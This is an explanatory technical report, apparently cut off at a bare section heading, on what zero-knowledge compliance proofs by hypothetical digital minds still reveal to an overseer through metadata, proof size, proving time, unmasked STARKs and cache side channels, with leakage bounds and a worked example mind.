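# Information that zero-knowledge compliance proofs still leak

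## What a zero-knowledge compliance proof hides, and how a leak is measured

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without showing why. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since 1985, and the cryptocurrency Zcash has used them since 2016 to let strangers check a payment without seeing who paid whom or how much. A more speculative use involves digital minds, meaning persons or other thinking beings that run as software. A society that housed such minds might want assurance that their computations follow certain rules, for instance that no mind runs a second, suffering mind inside itself. An inspector who read the computations to check this would be reading the minds' thoughts. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the rules were followed without revealing those thoughts.

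The mind would first publish a commitment, a short string computed from its execution trace that ties the mind to that trace without disclosing it. The execution trace is the step-by-step record of the mind's computation, and its length is the number of steps. The mind would then produce a compliance proof, which shows that the committed computation passes a predicate, a rule written as a yes-or-no test. Each proof would cover one interval, a stretch of the mind's running time. The overseer would receive, check and file the proof. In cryptography, the witness is the secret data that makes the claim true, which here is the mind's computation. The statement is what the proof establishes, together with every public input to the check.

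A zero-knowledge compliance proof hides the witness, but the overseer still sees metadata, which is everything it can observe apart from the witness. This includes when proofs arrive, how often they arrive, how large they are, which predicate each one concerns, and whether an expected proof is missing. An overseer that keeps its files for years accumulates a great deal of metadata. Designers of such a scheme need to know how much the metadata reveals about the mind and what trade-offs are involved in making it reveal less.

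### A proposal about a possible future

No such regime exists for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, explain why someone might want one: an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, so regulation may have to reach harms that occur entirely in private thought. They offer this tentatively, as one of many propositions they do not officially endorse. They suggest an inspector, itself a digital mind, that would get full access, report whether a crime is under way, and discard its memory of the visit. A compliance proof would do a similar job without giving an inspector access. The forum post *digital minds must be protected from torture* leaves open how a government could monitor privately owned computers closely enough to prevent abuse without seriously harming privacy.

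*Secure homes for digital people*, an essay on protecting a digital person's code from whoever controls the hardware, seeks to hide only the state of a brain simulation and accepts leaking the fact that it is running. This looks safe for a single moment but less so over years of proofs, because when and how hard the simulation runs may depend on that state.

Existing systems prove facts about today's AI models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that gives auditors proofs about a model and its inputs, as evidence for deciding whether it complies with regulation. It is the closest existing work to a compliance proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about the training of language models, explicitly separates public inputs from secret ones. The declared architecture, the objective, the evaluation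 text, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score are public, while the weights and intermediate activations form the secret witness. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly reveals some digests, the budgets, and the fact that training satisfied the policy. Architecture and budget are fairly dull facts about a product, but for a mind they would be facts about how someone is made and how much they run.

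*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, rates zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs as "Requires R&D". None of the four vendors in its evidence base sells them, and for frontier models their overhead is currently orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Evidence from existing systems can therefore suggest what kinds of leak to expect, but is much less informative about their size for a mind.

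The general idea of oversight without intrusion is older. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, discusses surveillance that would extract only the security-relevant fact, the way a bomb-sniffing dog reveals whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about it. Garfinkel applies the idea to treaties, where inspection often exposes more than compliance, and suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a party runs only algorithms with approved features. Two of Garfinkel's cautions also apply to minds. First, proving that something exists nowhere is much harder than proving that it exists somewhere. A mind could prove that its committed computation contains no forbidden process and still be unable to prove that it runs nothing else on another machine. Second, a method that removes the privacy objection to enforcing just laws also removes it for unjust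 ones.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem these proofs address as a choice between disclosing too much to prove a fact and giving up whatever proving it would have secured. For example, showing a driver's licence at a bar discloses a name and address along with an age. A compliance proof hides the name and address, but its arrival time and size are still visible.

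*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms that best locate this remaining leak. It describes structured transparency as a system that enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Within such a system, input privacy means that a party can process or carry information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed letter. Output privacy means that the rightful recipient of a result cannot use it to infer facts that the sender meant to keep private, which an envelope cannot prevent because the recipient opens it.

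A compliance proof has strong input privacy, but its metadata is a problem of output privacy, because sizes and dates are part of what the overseer rightfully receives. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, lists zero-knowledge proofs among the tools for input verification. Its main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which alters data at random so that no one can recover individual entries with confidence. Containing the metadata would therefore require a different technique from the one that makes compliance proofs possible.

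### What the definition covers

"Reveals nothing" has an exact meaning, which determines what a proof can still leak. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes two machines, a prover and a verifier, that read the same statement $x$ and exchange messages. The verifier may toss coins and must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of $x$. If $x$ is true, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. If $x$ is false, even a cheating prover can make the verifier accept only with very small probability.

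Those conditions concern truth. To define secrecy, Goldwasser and colleagues start from the idea that a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient could not have produced it alone.

1. Take a true statement $x$ and let a verifier, honest or cheating, talk with the prover. Write down the whole conversation. The coin tosses make this a probability distribution over conversations.
2. Build another machine, the simulator. It receives $x$ and the verifier's program. It has no witness and no prover to consult, it must also run in polynomial time, and it prints a made-up conversation.
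3. Hand one conversation, real or made up, to a distinguisher, a polynomial-time machine that outputs 0 or 1.
4. The proof is zero-knowledge if every polynomial-time verifier has a simulator such that every distinguisher outputs 1 with practically the same probability in both cases.

If a simulator exists, anything the verifier could compute from the real conversation could also be computed from one it generated without the prover's help. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the verifier to a reporter considering whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can already write out the conversation they would have, there is no reason to call.

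*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) distinguishes three grades of zero knowledge. In perfect zero knowledge, the real and simulated distributions are identical. In statistical zero knowledge, they differ by a negligible amount. In computational zero knowledge, they may differ more, but no polynomial-time test can distinguish them. Scientific American reports that a proof system by Ilango, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, uses a still looser criterion, under which the system might conceivably be insecure but nobody could prove that it is. In exchange, the proofs need no back-and-forth and cannot establish a false statement. The choice of grade hardly matters for metadata, because all of them concern what a proof reveals about the secret to someone who already has the statement.

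Garfinkel explains the idea with a game that shows both the strength of the definition and its limit. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces what the total will be once she has emptied a cup into it. Bob picks the cup, Alice pours, and they count. If the cups differ, the announcement fits at most one of them, so Bob catches her at least half the time, and repeating the game makes him as sure as he likes. If each cup holds at most 100 balls and Alice draws the bucket's number afresh each round, evenly from 0 to 999,999, the announced total looks like a random number below a million, whatever the cups hold. Bob could therefore invent the record of a round himself by making up a total, picking a cup, and noting that the count agreed. His invented records and the true ones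 differ in distribution by at most one part in ten thousand.

If Bob has a stopwatch, he can estimate the number of balls from how long the pour takes, since a cup of ninety balls takes longer to empty than a cup of three. By the definition, the game is still as close to zero-knowledge as before, because the record he had to imitate contained a total, a choice and a count, but no durations.

A compliance proof has the same gap and others. The simulator receives the statement, so the definition of zero knowledge treats everything in the statement as already known, including the predicate, the date of the interval, the commitment, and any declared limit on resources. If a designer moves a fact from the witness into the statement, the proof no longer protects that fact, but it is still zero-knowledge.

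Proof size is also treated as public. In the 1985 definition, the length of a conversation depends only on the length of the statement, so the simulator can always produce a conversation of the right length. If a proof instead grew with the number of steps in a secret trace, a simulator without that number would produce conversations of the wrong length, and a distinguisher could detect them by counting characters. To keep the proof zero-knowledge, the designer includes the number of steps, exact or rounded, in the public statement. Modern proofs are short, but their size can still depend on the computation. *zkLLMPoT* states that proof size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports proofs of constant size for any model, which removes the leak through proof size, though a longer computation still takes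 longer to prove.

The zero-knowledge guarantee does not cover the arrival times, delays or frequency of messages, because the distinguisher reads the messages without learning when they arrived, and the simulator may take any polynomial time to write its version. The guarantee also does not cover the absence of a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues measure knowledge only for true statements, and when a statement is false the prover "gives up". An overseer expecting a proof by noon learns a lot if the prover gives up. All of this assumes that the proof system does hide its witness, which needs to be checked separately.

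### Whether size has to show

Theorists long assumed that some leakage of input size was unavoidable. In *Hiding the Input-Size in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Lindell, Nissim and Orlandi examined this assumption for protocols in which two parties compute a joint function of their private inputs. They say it is somewhat overstated to claim, as people usually do, that the parties learn only the output, because the standard definitions treat the input sizes as known. Two companies that used such a protocol to find their common clients would each learn how many clients the other had.

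Hiding the size of one party's input is provably possible for every function with a fixed-length output, given fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The first party encrypts its input and sends it to the second. The second party computes the function on that encrypted input and its own input, then returns the encrypted answer, using a variant of the encryption that conceals how it computed the answer. The reply has the same length whatever the size of the second party's input. If the output length varies, the parties must first compute that length exactly, because a generous upper limit would reveal the size of the hidden input.

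A protocol can hide the sizes of both inputs when it computes some functions, such as equality, the mean, the median or which number is larger. This is impossible for other functions, including set intersection, because they require messages that grow with the inputs, and the length of those messages would reveal the sizes.

A compliance check resembles the favourable case, because only the mind's input has a size worth hiding and the output is a single yes or no. The impossibility result would matter if the overseer also had a long secret input, such as a confidential list of forbidden patterns to compare with the whole trace. But the positive theorem assumes semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol and study what they see. An overseer demands a proof because it will not assume the mind follows the protocol. Lindell and colleagues leave cheating parties to future work. Proving security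 against a cheater is difficult because it needs a simulator that extracts the cheater's input, which may be vastly longer than anything the cheater sent. The paper also sets aside leaks through response time.

A prover can sometimes hide the size of its input from a distrustful verifier. Lindell and colleagues point to zero-knowledge sets, in which a prover commits to a set and later proves that particular items do or do not belong to it, without revealing how many items it holds. A cruder but more general remedy is padding, which adds work, data or delay so that different computations look the same from outside. Lindell and colleagues note that padding input sizes requires an upper limit fixed in advance and makes every run use as many resources as the largest case.

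### Counting what leaks

The 1985 paper defines a way to measure a leak in bits. A prover communicates at most $f$ bits of knowledge if some simulator can produce conversations that no distinguisher separates from the real ones by more than $1 - 2^{-f}$. Zero knowledge is the case $f = 0$. If a simulator can produce an honest conversation with probability 1/4, the prover communicates at most two bits.

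Goldreich and Petrank describe a simple case where the formula fails. A prover tosses a coin and reveals the entire secret if it lands heads. A simulator that always prints nothing matches half of the conversations, so the formula gives one bit, the same as for a prover that answers a single yes-or-no question. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves found the formula inadequate and left it out of the later version of their paper.

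Goldreich and Petrank require that any measure of the knowledge gained never exceed the number of bits sent. Two of their measures satisfy this. In the oracle measure, a prover yields at most $k$ bits if a helper that sends only $k$ bits would let the verifier efficiently compute everything it can efficiently compute after interacting with the prover. In the fraction measure, the simulator has no helper, and only a fraction of its output needs to have the right distribution. The knowledge is the negative logarithm of that fraction. The two measures differ by at most four bits. Goldreich and Petrank reject another measure, the length of the shortest hint fixed in advance, because it can assign a very large value to a protocol that sends a single bit.

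The oracle measure justifies a simple rule for metadata. Suppose that the proofs themselves are zero-knowledge and that the metadata can take $N$ different forms. Number the forms. A helper that names the one that occurred needs $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up, and given that number the simulator can make up everything else. This gives the leakage bound:

$$L = \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of different observations possible. The bound also has a direct reading in terms of guessing. Whatever secret the overseer is trying to guess, seeing one of $N$ possible observations multiplies its chance of being right by at most $N$, averaged over the observations. An overseer with one chance in a thousand beforehand and 80 possible observations ends with at most 80 in a thousand.

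Entropy, the average information in an observation, is the more familiar quantity. If the $i$-th observation has probability $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

$H$ never exceeds $L$, and it equals $L$ only when all $N$ observations are equally likely. Computing $H$ requires the probability of each observation, and therefore a model of how the mind spends its time. Computing $L$ only requires counting the possible observations from outside, which the designer controls. Designing by $L$ is therefore more practical, even though it overstates the usual leak.

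Neither number measures how useful a leak is. Goldreich and Petrank give two cases in which information and knowledge differ. A random string has full entropy but conveys no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced one by tossing coins. If both parties already hold a number, its prime factors add no information in the entropy sense, because the number determines them, but they let the recipient do things that were infeasible before. The first case is more common in metadata. For example, if a busy network delays a proof, the delay has entropy, but the overseer learns nothing about the mind from it.

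### An example mind

All the calculations use one invented mind. Its figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they do not estimate what any real mind would need. The mind files proofs for 144 ten-minute intervals a day. The trace of an interval has between $2^{30}$ steps (about a billion) and $2^{40}$ (about a trillion), spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is equally likely. The mind proves seven of ten predicates in every interval. It proves each of the other three only when something in the interval triggers it, which happens in 5% of intervals.

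The overseer sees the trace length rounded up to a power of two, from $2^{31}$ to $2^{40}$. There are 10 possible sizes, or 3.3 bits per proof, and all proofs for an interval share the same size because they concern the same trace. Each of the three triggered predicates can be present or absent, giving eight combinations, or 3 more bits. The entropy column in the table is also calculated assuming that sizes and triggers are all independent of one another and across intervals.

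| What the overseer sees | Possible observations | Leakage bound (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded trace length | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Seven predicates, always proven | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three predicates, proven when triggered | 8 | 3 | 0.86 |
| One interval in all | 80 | 6.32 | 4.18 |
| One day of 144 intervals | $80^{144}$ | 910 | 602 |

These numbers are low mainly because the statement rounds the number of steps. If it gave the exact number, there would be roughly $2^{40}$ possible lengths, and the bound for size alone would be almost 40 bits per interval instead of 3.3. A leakage bound covers only the observations it counts, and these figures leave out timing because they assume delivery on a fixed schedule. If an overseer could log the second at which each delivery arrived within a ten-minute window, there would be 600 times as many possible observations. That could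 leak as much as 9.2 more bits per interval, which is more than size and triggers together.

The 910 bits a day are an upper bound that the actual leak will rarely reach, and they would fit in a single text message. If the mind thinks hard every morning and idles every night, most of each day's sizes are predictable from the day before, and their entropy falls well below 602 bits. Some of the remaining entropy will reflect only the length of a document the mind was reading.

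The ceiling limits only the average leak, however, and a single rare event can leak far more. A triggered predicate that fires one time in twenty adds 1 bit to the ceiling and 0.29 bits to the entropy, but when it fires, the overseer learns 4.3 bits. If the predicate concerns the creation of another mind, for example, the overseer may care more about it than about all the sizes in the file.

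## Checking that the proof system and the prover keep the witness hidden

The bound of 910 bits a day for the example mind assumes that the proofs reveal nothing about the trace itself. Anyone designing or judging a scheme should check this assumption first, because software called zero-knowledge can fail to hide the witness, and leaked metadata hardly matters if the proofs also reveal the mind's thoughts.

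### Proofs that lack zero knowledge

Many people use "zero-knowledge" software for a different property, succinctness, meaning that proofs are short and quick to check however long the computation was. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other, points out that a succinct proof does not by itself hide the witness. This may not matter for a cryptocurrency network that uses proofs only to save work, but it would matter to a digital mind.

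SP1, made by the company Succinct, produces proofs that an ordinary program ran correctly, so a designer might choose it to prove facts about a mind's computation. Its basic proofs are STARKs, which are built from hash functions. In November 2026, Succinct's *Security Model* still warned that individual STARK proofs in SP1 "do not currently satisfy the zero-knowledge property". SP1 can also wrap a STARK in a second proof, of a type called Groth16 or PLONK, which shows that the STARK is valid. This second proof is zero-knowledge and keeps the STARK hidden as part of its witness. An overseer should therefore receive only the second proof, not the STARK.

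A raw STARK leaks information about the execution trace through the values the prover opens. The prover lays out the trace as a table with one row per step. It turns each column into a polynomial whose values at a fixed set of points are the column's entries, then commits to the polynomial's values at many other points. The checker picks some of those other points at random, and the prover opens the values there. Each opened value is a weighted sum of all the entries in its column, with weights that anyone can calculate.

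Suppose a column has only two entries, $a$ at the point 1 and $b$ at the point −1. The polynomial is

$$w(X) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}X.$$

Suppose a trace column has two entries, $a$ and $b$, encoded as the line that equals $a$ at $1$ and $b$ at $-1$. Opening it at 3 reveals $2a-b$ and opening it at 5 reveals $3a-2b$, which together give both entries. A real column may have a million entries and only a hundred or so openings, so the overseer usually cannot solve for the whole trace. But if it suspects that the mind was doing one of a thousand things, and can reproduce the trace for each, it can usually identify the right one from a single opened value. SP1 works with 31-bit numbers, so a hundred openings could reveal up to 3,100 bits about each column in a single proof, more than three times the example mind's daily bound for metadata.

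Masking prevents this by adding a random polynomial that is zero wherever the trace has an entry, such as $r(X^2-1)$ in the example, with $r$ drawn at random from all the numbers the system uses. The trace entries at 1 and −1 stay the same, but the opening at 3 becomes $2a-b+8r$, which is equally likely to be any of those numbers, regardless of $a$ and $b$. But one random number protects only one opening. The opening at 5 is now $3a-2b+24r$, and subtracting it from three times the opening at 3 cancels $r$ and reveals $3a-b$.

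A real STARK needs enough randomness to cover every opening. Haböck and Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, calculated how much. They replace each column's polynomial $w_i$ with

$$\hat{w}_i(X) = w_i(X) + v_H(X)\,r_i(X),$$

where $v_H$ is zero at every trace point and $r_i$ has $h$ random coefficients. For a common construction, it suffices that

$$h \geq 2d\,(e\,n_{\text{DEEP}} + n_{\text{FRI}}) + n_{\text{FRI}}.$$

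The two $n$ terms count DEEP openings and FRI openings. A DEEP opening uses a point from a larger number system and reveals as much as $e$ ordinary openings. The factor of 2 accounts for rules that compare neighbouring rows. The prover also opens an auxiliary polynomial in $d$ pieces, which reveal more about the trace. With one DEEP opening, 100 FRI openings, $e=4$ and $d=2$, each column needs 516 random coefficients, which is very few compared with a million entries.

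Even with masked columns, the proof can still leak information about the witness. The prover must show that the committed values come from a polynomial of limited size. To do this, it repeatedly folds them into a polynomial half as large, then reveals the small one that remains. Each fold also halves the room for randomness, so the last step can expose a folded version of the witness. Haböck and Kindi explain that adding one more random polynomial before the folding starts prevents this leak. They estimate that masking multiplies the arithmetic for each column by about $1 + 4/(3\log_2 |H|)$, where $|H|$ is the number of rows. For a million rows, that is an increase of about 7%.

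Their guarantee assumes an honest verifier, which picks its openings at random as the protocol prescribes, but an overseer might not do so. The usual solution is to derive the openings from a hash of the proof so far, which also removes the back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

Experts had overlooked these details. Haböck and Kindi list gaps in three systems, Plonky2, RISC Zero and Triton, and in an earlier summary by Haböck. RISC Zero, which like SP1 proves the execution of ordinary programs, responded with an advisory on 15 July 2024. The advisory covered all versions up to 1.0.2, according to GitLab's *RISC Zero zkVM notes on zero-knowledge* (2024). The maintainers knew of no attack, but they cautioned users who depended on privacy.

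The evidence is mixed on whether RISC Zero has since fixed the problem. Haböck and Kindi say in a footnote that the developers have patched the gaps. But in May 2026, GitLab's database still listed no solution, and Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting risc0-zkvm package* (2024) listed no fixed version. Vulnerability databases can be out of date, so the company's own account deserves more weight. The April 2026 version of RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* says that the company aims for perfect zero knowledge but has not written a proof that the system achieves it. It urges caution where privacy is critical and warns that RISC Zero's basic proofs leak the length of execution. A designer in late 2026 should assume that SP1's raw STARKs leak and that RISC Zero's system has not been proven zero-knowledge.

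The overseer's ordinary check will not reveal missing masks, because an unmasked proof also passes it. A quick test is to prove the same interval twice. Masking normally uses fresh randomness, so identical proofs strongly suggest that masking is missing. Different proofs are much weaker evidence that the masking is adequate, because a system with too few random coefficients would also produce them. If the proofs differ, the designer still needs a written zero-knowledge argument, and someone has to compare its parameters with those in the code.

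An overseer that keeps proofs for decades might eventually have a quantum computer. RISC Zero notes that its Groth16 wrapper is vulnerable to one. A quantum computer would let someone forge proofs, but it would not reveal the witnesses behind old ones, because Groth16's zero knowledge is perfect if the parties who set up the system did so honestly.

### Whoever generates the proof sees the witness

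Zero knowledge protects the witness from whoever receives a proof, but whoever makes the proof normally needs the whole witness in readable form, as RISC Zero warns its users. If a mind hired a company to prove its compliance, that company could read the thoughts the scheme was meant to protect. A mind that made its SP1 STARKs at home and paid someone else to wrap them would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it would be handing over unmasked proofs.

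A mind could solve this by generating its proofs on hardware it controls, but most minds would probably have to rent the hardware. Making a proof typically takes thousands of times as much work as running the computation directly, and a lot of memory. Even at a factor of 1,000, a mind would need a thousand times the hardware it runs on for its proofs to keep pace with its thoughts.

The mind can rent more safely by using a secure enclave, such as Intel's SGX, which is a sealed-off part of a processor. The mind sends its witness encrypted, and the enclave decrypts it and makes the proof. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024) point out in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* that the machine's owner might still extract the witness through a flaw in the enclave or by observing memory use after decryption. The mind would have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody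 found such a flaw.

Cryptographers have also developed private delegation, in which outside servers do the work without seeing the witness. In collaborative proving, the prover splits the witness into shares, and several servers use them to make the proof jointly. According to Fang, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative zkSNARKs with Sublinear Prover Time and Constant Proof Size*, each server traditionally worked at least as long as a single prover would, so splitting the job added privacy but not speed. But *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK and Its Application to Fully Distributed Proof Delegation* reports that 128 servers handled a circuit of $2^{21}$ gates, or elementary operations, over 30 times faster than a local prover. Servers can reconstruct the witness if enough of them pool their shares, so an overseer that ran the servers, or could compel their operators, could learn it.

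Other methods need only one server. In *Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data* (Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues, 2024), the server computes the proof on encrypted data, for statements of up to $2^{20}$ constraints (the equations that encode a computation). *Single-Server Private Outsourcing of zk-SNARKs* (Abbaszadeh, Hafezi and colleagues, 2025) instead encrypts the part of the work that takes the most computation. The server learns nothing about the witness, the statement or the proof. Compared with local proving, the client does up to 18 times less computation and gets the proof up to 8 times sooner.

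These methods would not yet be enough for the example mind. Its intervals have between $2^{30}$ and $2^{40}$ steps. Even if each step needed only one constraint, an interval would be about a thousand to a million times the size of the largest job that Gama and colleagues report. The mind could cut an interval into smaller pieces, but it would still have to delegate all of them every ten minutes. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as thinking, an eighteenfold saving would still leave it at about 55 times as much.

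Private delegation also reveals metadata to the server's operator, who can see when a job arrives and how much work the server does, even if they learn nothing else. To check whether a scheme exposes the witness to another party, a designer can list every machine that ever holds a readable trace, an unmasked STARK or enough shares to rebuild the witness, and identify who controls each one.

### Proving time that depends on secret values

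The time it takes to generate a proof can reveal information about the witness, even if the proof itself hides the witness perfectly. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020), in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, found that proving time in Zcash depended on the secret amount of money in a transaction. According to topicsec's seminar notes on the paper, the prover added up one product for each number in the witness and skipped the zeros to save time. Proving time therefore depended on how many numbers were not zero, which tended to rise with the amount. The relation is loose (in binary, 1,023 has ten ones and 1,024 has only one), but an observer could still estimate a payment's rough size from the timing.

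On Stanford University's page for the paper, the researchers say that proving time and transaction amount are "strongly correlated". They add that the leak may be hard to measure and exploit remotely in Zcash. An outsider does not usually know when a wallet started a proof, so they can infer little about how long it took from when the transaction arrives.

An overseer of digital minds would be better placed than a Zcash attacker to measure proving time. It would know when each interval ended, so if the mind began proving at once and sent the proof as soon as it was ready, the delay before the proof arrived would be roughly the proving time. The overseer would also see a new proof every ten minutes, probably from the same hardware. The Zcash attack might work on recurring payments and monitored proving services, and a compliance regime could resemble both.

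A security audit of Penumbra, another private cryptocurrency, found such a difference of only about 2%. In Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, 100 proofs for spending a tiny amount took an average of 341.16 milliseconds, and 100 for spending nothing took 334.80. (One sentence in the report reverses the direction, but the measurements are clear.) Both proofs had 34,630 constraints, so the size of the statement cannot explain the gap. Zellic rated the finding informational and of low likelihood. Penumbra Labs acknowledged it and considered it outside its threat model.

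That may be reasonable for a wallet, but a small timing difference reveals more when many proofs are measured. The error ranges in Zellic's measurements imply that single runs varied by roughly 4 to 7 milliseconds, about as much as the difference being measured, so one proof would be weak evidence about the amount. Averaging 100 proofs would reduce the noise tenfold and make the difference easy to see. An overseer could average a mind's proofs in the same way, provided whatever affected the timing stayed the same for long enough.

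The leak would be a particular problem for filler proofs, the valid proofs about empty computation that a mind might send so that idle and busy periods look alike. An empty trace may be mostly zeros, so if the prover skips zeros, a filler proof will be ready sooner than a real one of the same size, and its timing will reveal that it is filler. A designer can test for this by repeatedly proving an empty trace and a busy one of equal length and comparing the times. The best fix is a prover that does the same work whatever the values are. Zellic recommended that Penumbra's developers find out whether Arkworks, the library they used, could guarantee this. Sending every proof at a fixed time would hide the difference from the overseer, but not from anyone who could observe the machine.

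### Leaks through a shared processor

Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Programs on the same processor compete for space in it, so one program can time its own memory accesses to detect which parts of memory another has used. In the ordinary Intel processors that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, data from the cache arrives within about 40 clock cycles, while data from main memory can take up to 300.

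Mukherjee and colleagues found that many libraries for zero-knowledge proofs use memory in ways that depend on secret numbers. The arithmetic in these proofs is done modulo a large prime. When some libraries add two numbers, they subtract the prime only if the sum is at least as large as the prime, and the cache can reveal whether they did. In Poseidon, a popular hash function for such proofs, this typically revealed one bit of each 31-bit number, and nine bits in the cases most favourable to an attacker. Reinforced Concrete, a hash function that looks up values in a table, leaked much more. The more precise of two measuring techniques recovered nearly half of its input on average.

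Masking does not prevent these leaks, because the random values pass through the same code as the secret ones. STARKs have some natural protection. Their hash functions process values of the trace polynomial, each of which mixes all the entries in a column, so a few leaked bits of each value are hard to turn back into a trace. Mukherjee and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack on any working proof system. They also report a specialist's view that buying a way to break into the whole machine would often be cheaper for attackers.

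The fix is constant-time code, which performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret values are. It slowed Poseidon by 7% to 16% in the four versions that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. A whole proof would slow down by less if only the hashing changed. Compilers sometimes reintroduce branches that a programmer has removed, so someone has to test the compiled program as well as read the source. The researchers recommend an automated tool for this, and say that, to their knowledge, none of the security audits of these libraries had considered timing attacks.

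A more recent attack did work from start to finish. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary program on the same processor as a prover and recovered the architecture, but not the weights or inputs, of the neural network whose computation it was proving. They tested two well-known image-recognition networks on two proof systems. From a single run, they identified 98.6% of the operations and 93.2% of settings such as the number of channels in a layer. For one of the networks, ResNet-18, they recovered the complete sequence of operations and all the connections between them in 50 of 60 trials. They had first built a database by recording the same proof systems running other networks, and it already contained more than 90% of the configurations they needed.

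Constant-time arithmetic would not have prevented this leak, which came from the amount and pattern of memory work that each layer required. These depend on the layer's shape, not on the numbers in it. Deng and colleagues tested a defence that pads groups of similar layers to a common shape. For one network on one of the systems, the padding made proving take 53% longer and reduced the accuracy of the recovered settings from 92.7% to 24.6%. It does not hide the type of each operation, because that would require the prover to go through every possible type each time.

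These networks run the same layers on every input, so the leak mostly reveals how the network is built. If a mind uses different parts of itself for different tasks, someone with access to the cache might learn which parts were active in each interval, which is much closer to learning what the mind was thinking about. A dedicated machine would keep other customers' programs away from the cache, but it would not protect the cache from the machine's owner. The overseer should therefore not also be the company that rents out the proving hardware.

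## What proof size and proving time reveal about the amount of computation

The overseer may learn how long the trace was even if nobody but the mind learns any of the values in it. A longer trace takes longer to prove, and in many systems it also produces a larger proof. The evidence comes from zero-knowledge virtual machines such as SP1 and RISC Zero. Proofs about a mind should leak length in the same ways, but the measured sizes and times may not carry over, because the programs tested were far smaller than a mind would be.

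### Why a longer trace makes a larger proof

The table that holds an execution trace is long and narrow. In *ZK-Tracer*, a design for a chip that produces traces, Cui, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe tables with a few to a few hundred columns and possibly millions of rows. A STARK usually needs the number of rows to be a power of two, so the prover adds rows to reach the next one. In a datasheet for its virtual machine, RISC Zero (2023) gives the example of two programs that need 33,000 and 63,000 cycles (steps), but both end up with 65,536 rows and take equally long to prove. The rounding hides the difference between them, but the overseer can still tell either from a program that needs 70,000 cycles.

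Most of a STARK consists of evidence that the opened values match the commitment. This evidence takes the form of Merkle paths, as StarkWare's *STARK 101* (2023) notes of the small STARK that its students build. A Merkle path is a list of hashes that ties one value to a commitment, with one hash for each level of a binary tree. A tree over $N$ values has $\log_2 N$ levels. The prover also commits to each folded version of the polynomial, which is half as long as the one before. Each opening therefore needs a path of $\log_2 N$ hashes, another of $\log_2 N - 1$, and so on, which add up to about half the square of $\log_2 N$. With 32 bytes per hash, the size of the proof in bytes is roughly

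$$S \approx 16\,q\,(\log_2 bT)^2,$$

where $T$ is the rounded trace length, $q$ is the number of openings, and $b$ is the factor by which the prover extends each column before committing to it. The number of openings hardly depends on the trace. Since $q$ and $b$ are public, the overseer can solve for the length:

$$\log_2 T \approx \sqrt{\frac{S}{16q}} - \log_2 b.$$

The table uses $q=64$ and $b=4$, which are meant to give 128-bit security. RISC Zero made the measurements in 2023 on a laptop, without using its graphics processor.

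| Trace length | Size from the formula (kB) | Measured size (kB) | Measured proving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{15}$ | 296 | 201 | 3 |
| $2^{18}$ | 410 | 248 | 17 |
| $2^{20}$ | 496 | 273 | 82 |
| $2^{23}$ | 640 | 325 | 854 |
| $2^{30}$ | 1,049 | not measured | not measured |
| $2^{40}$ | 1,806 | not measured | not measured |

The measured proofs are smaller than the formula predicts and grow more slowly, probably because developers leave out hashes that several paths share. But when RISC Zero measured proofs for nine trace lengths, each length gave a different proof size, so an overseer could have identified the length from the size. At the top of the example mind's range, the formula predicts that the proof for a trace of $2^{40}$ rows is 85 kB larger than the proof for $2^{39}$ rows.

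Sometimes the overseer would not need the formula, because one STARK library documented on docs.rs has a function that reads the trace length directly from a proof. In some other systems, proof size is a noisier signal. Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* (2025) compares several virtual machines on the same tasks. In Stwo, doubling the length of a short computation reduced the proof size from 790 kB to 784 kB. In Jolt, each doubling increased the proof size by about 0.4 kB more than the previous doubling did. The square of a logarithm grows in this way, so a single proof size would be enough to identify the length.

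### Counting segments

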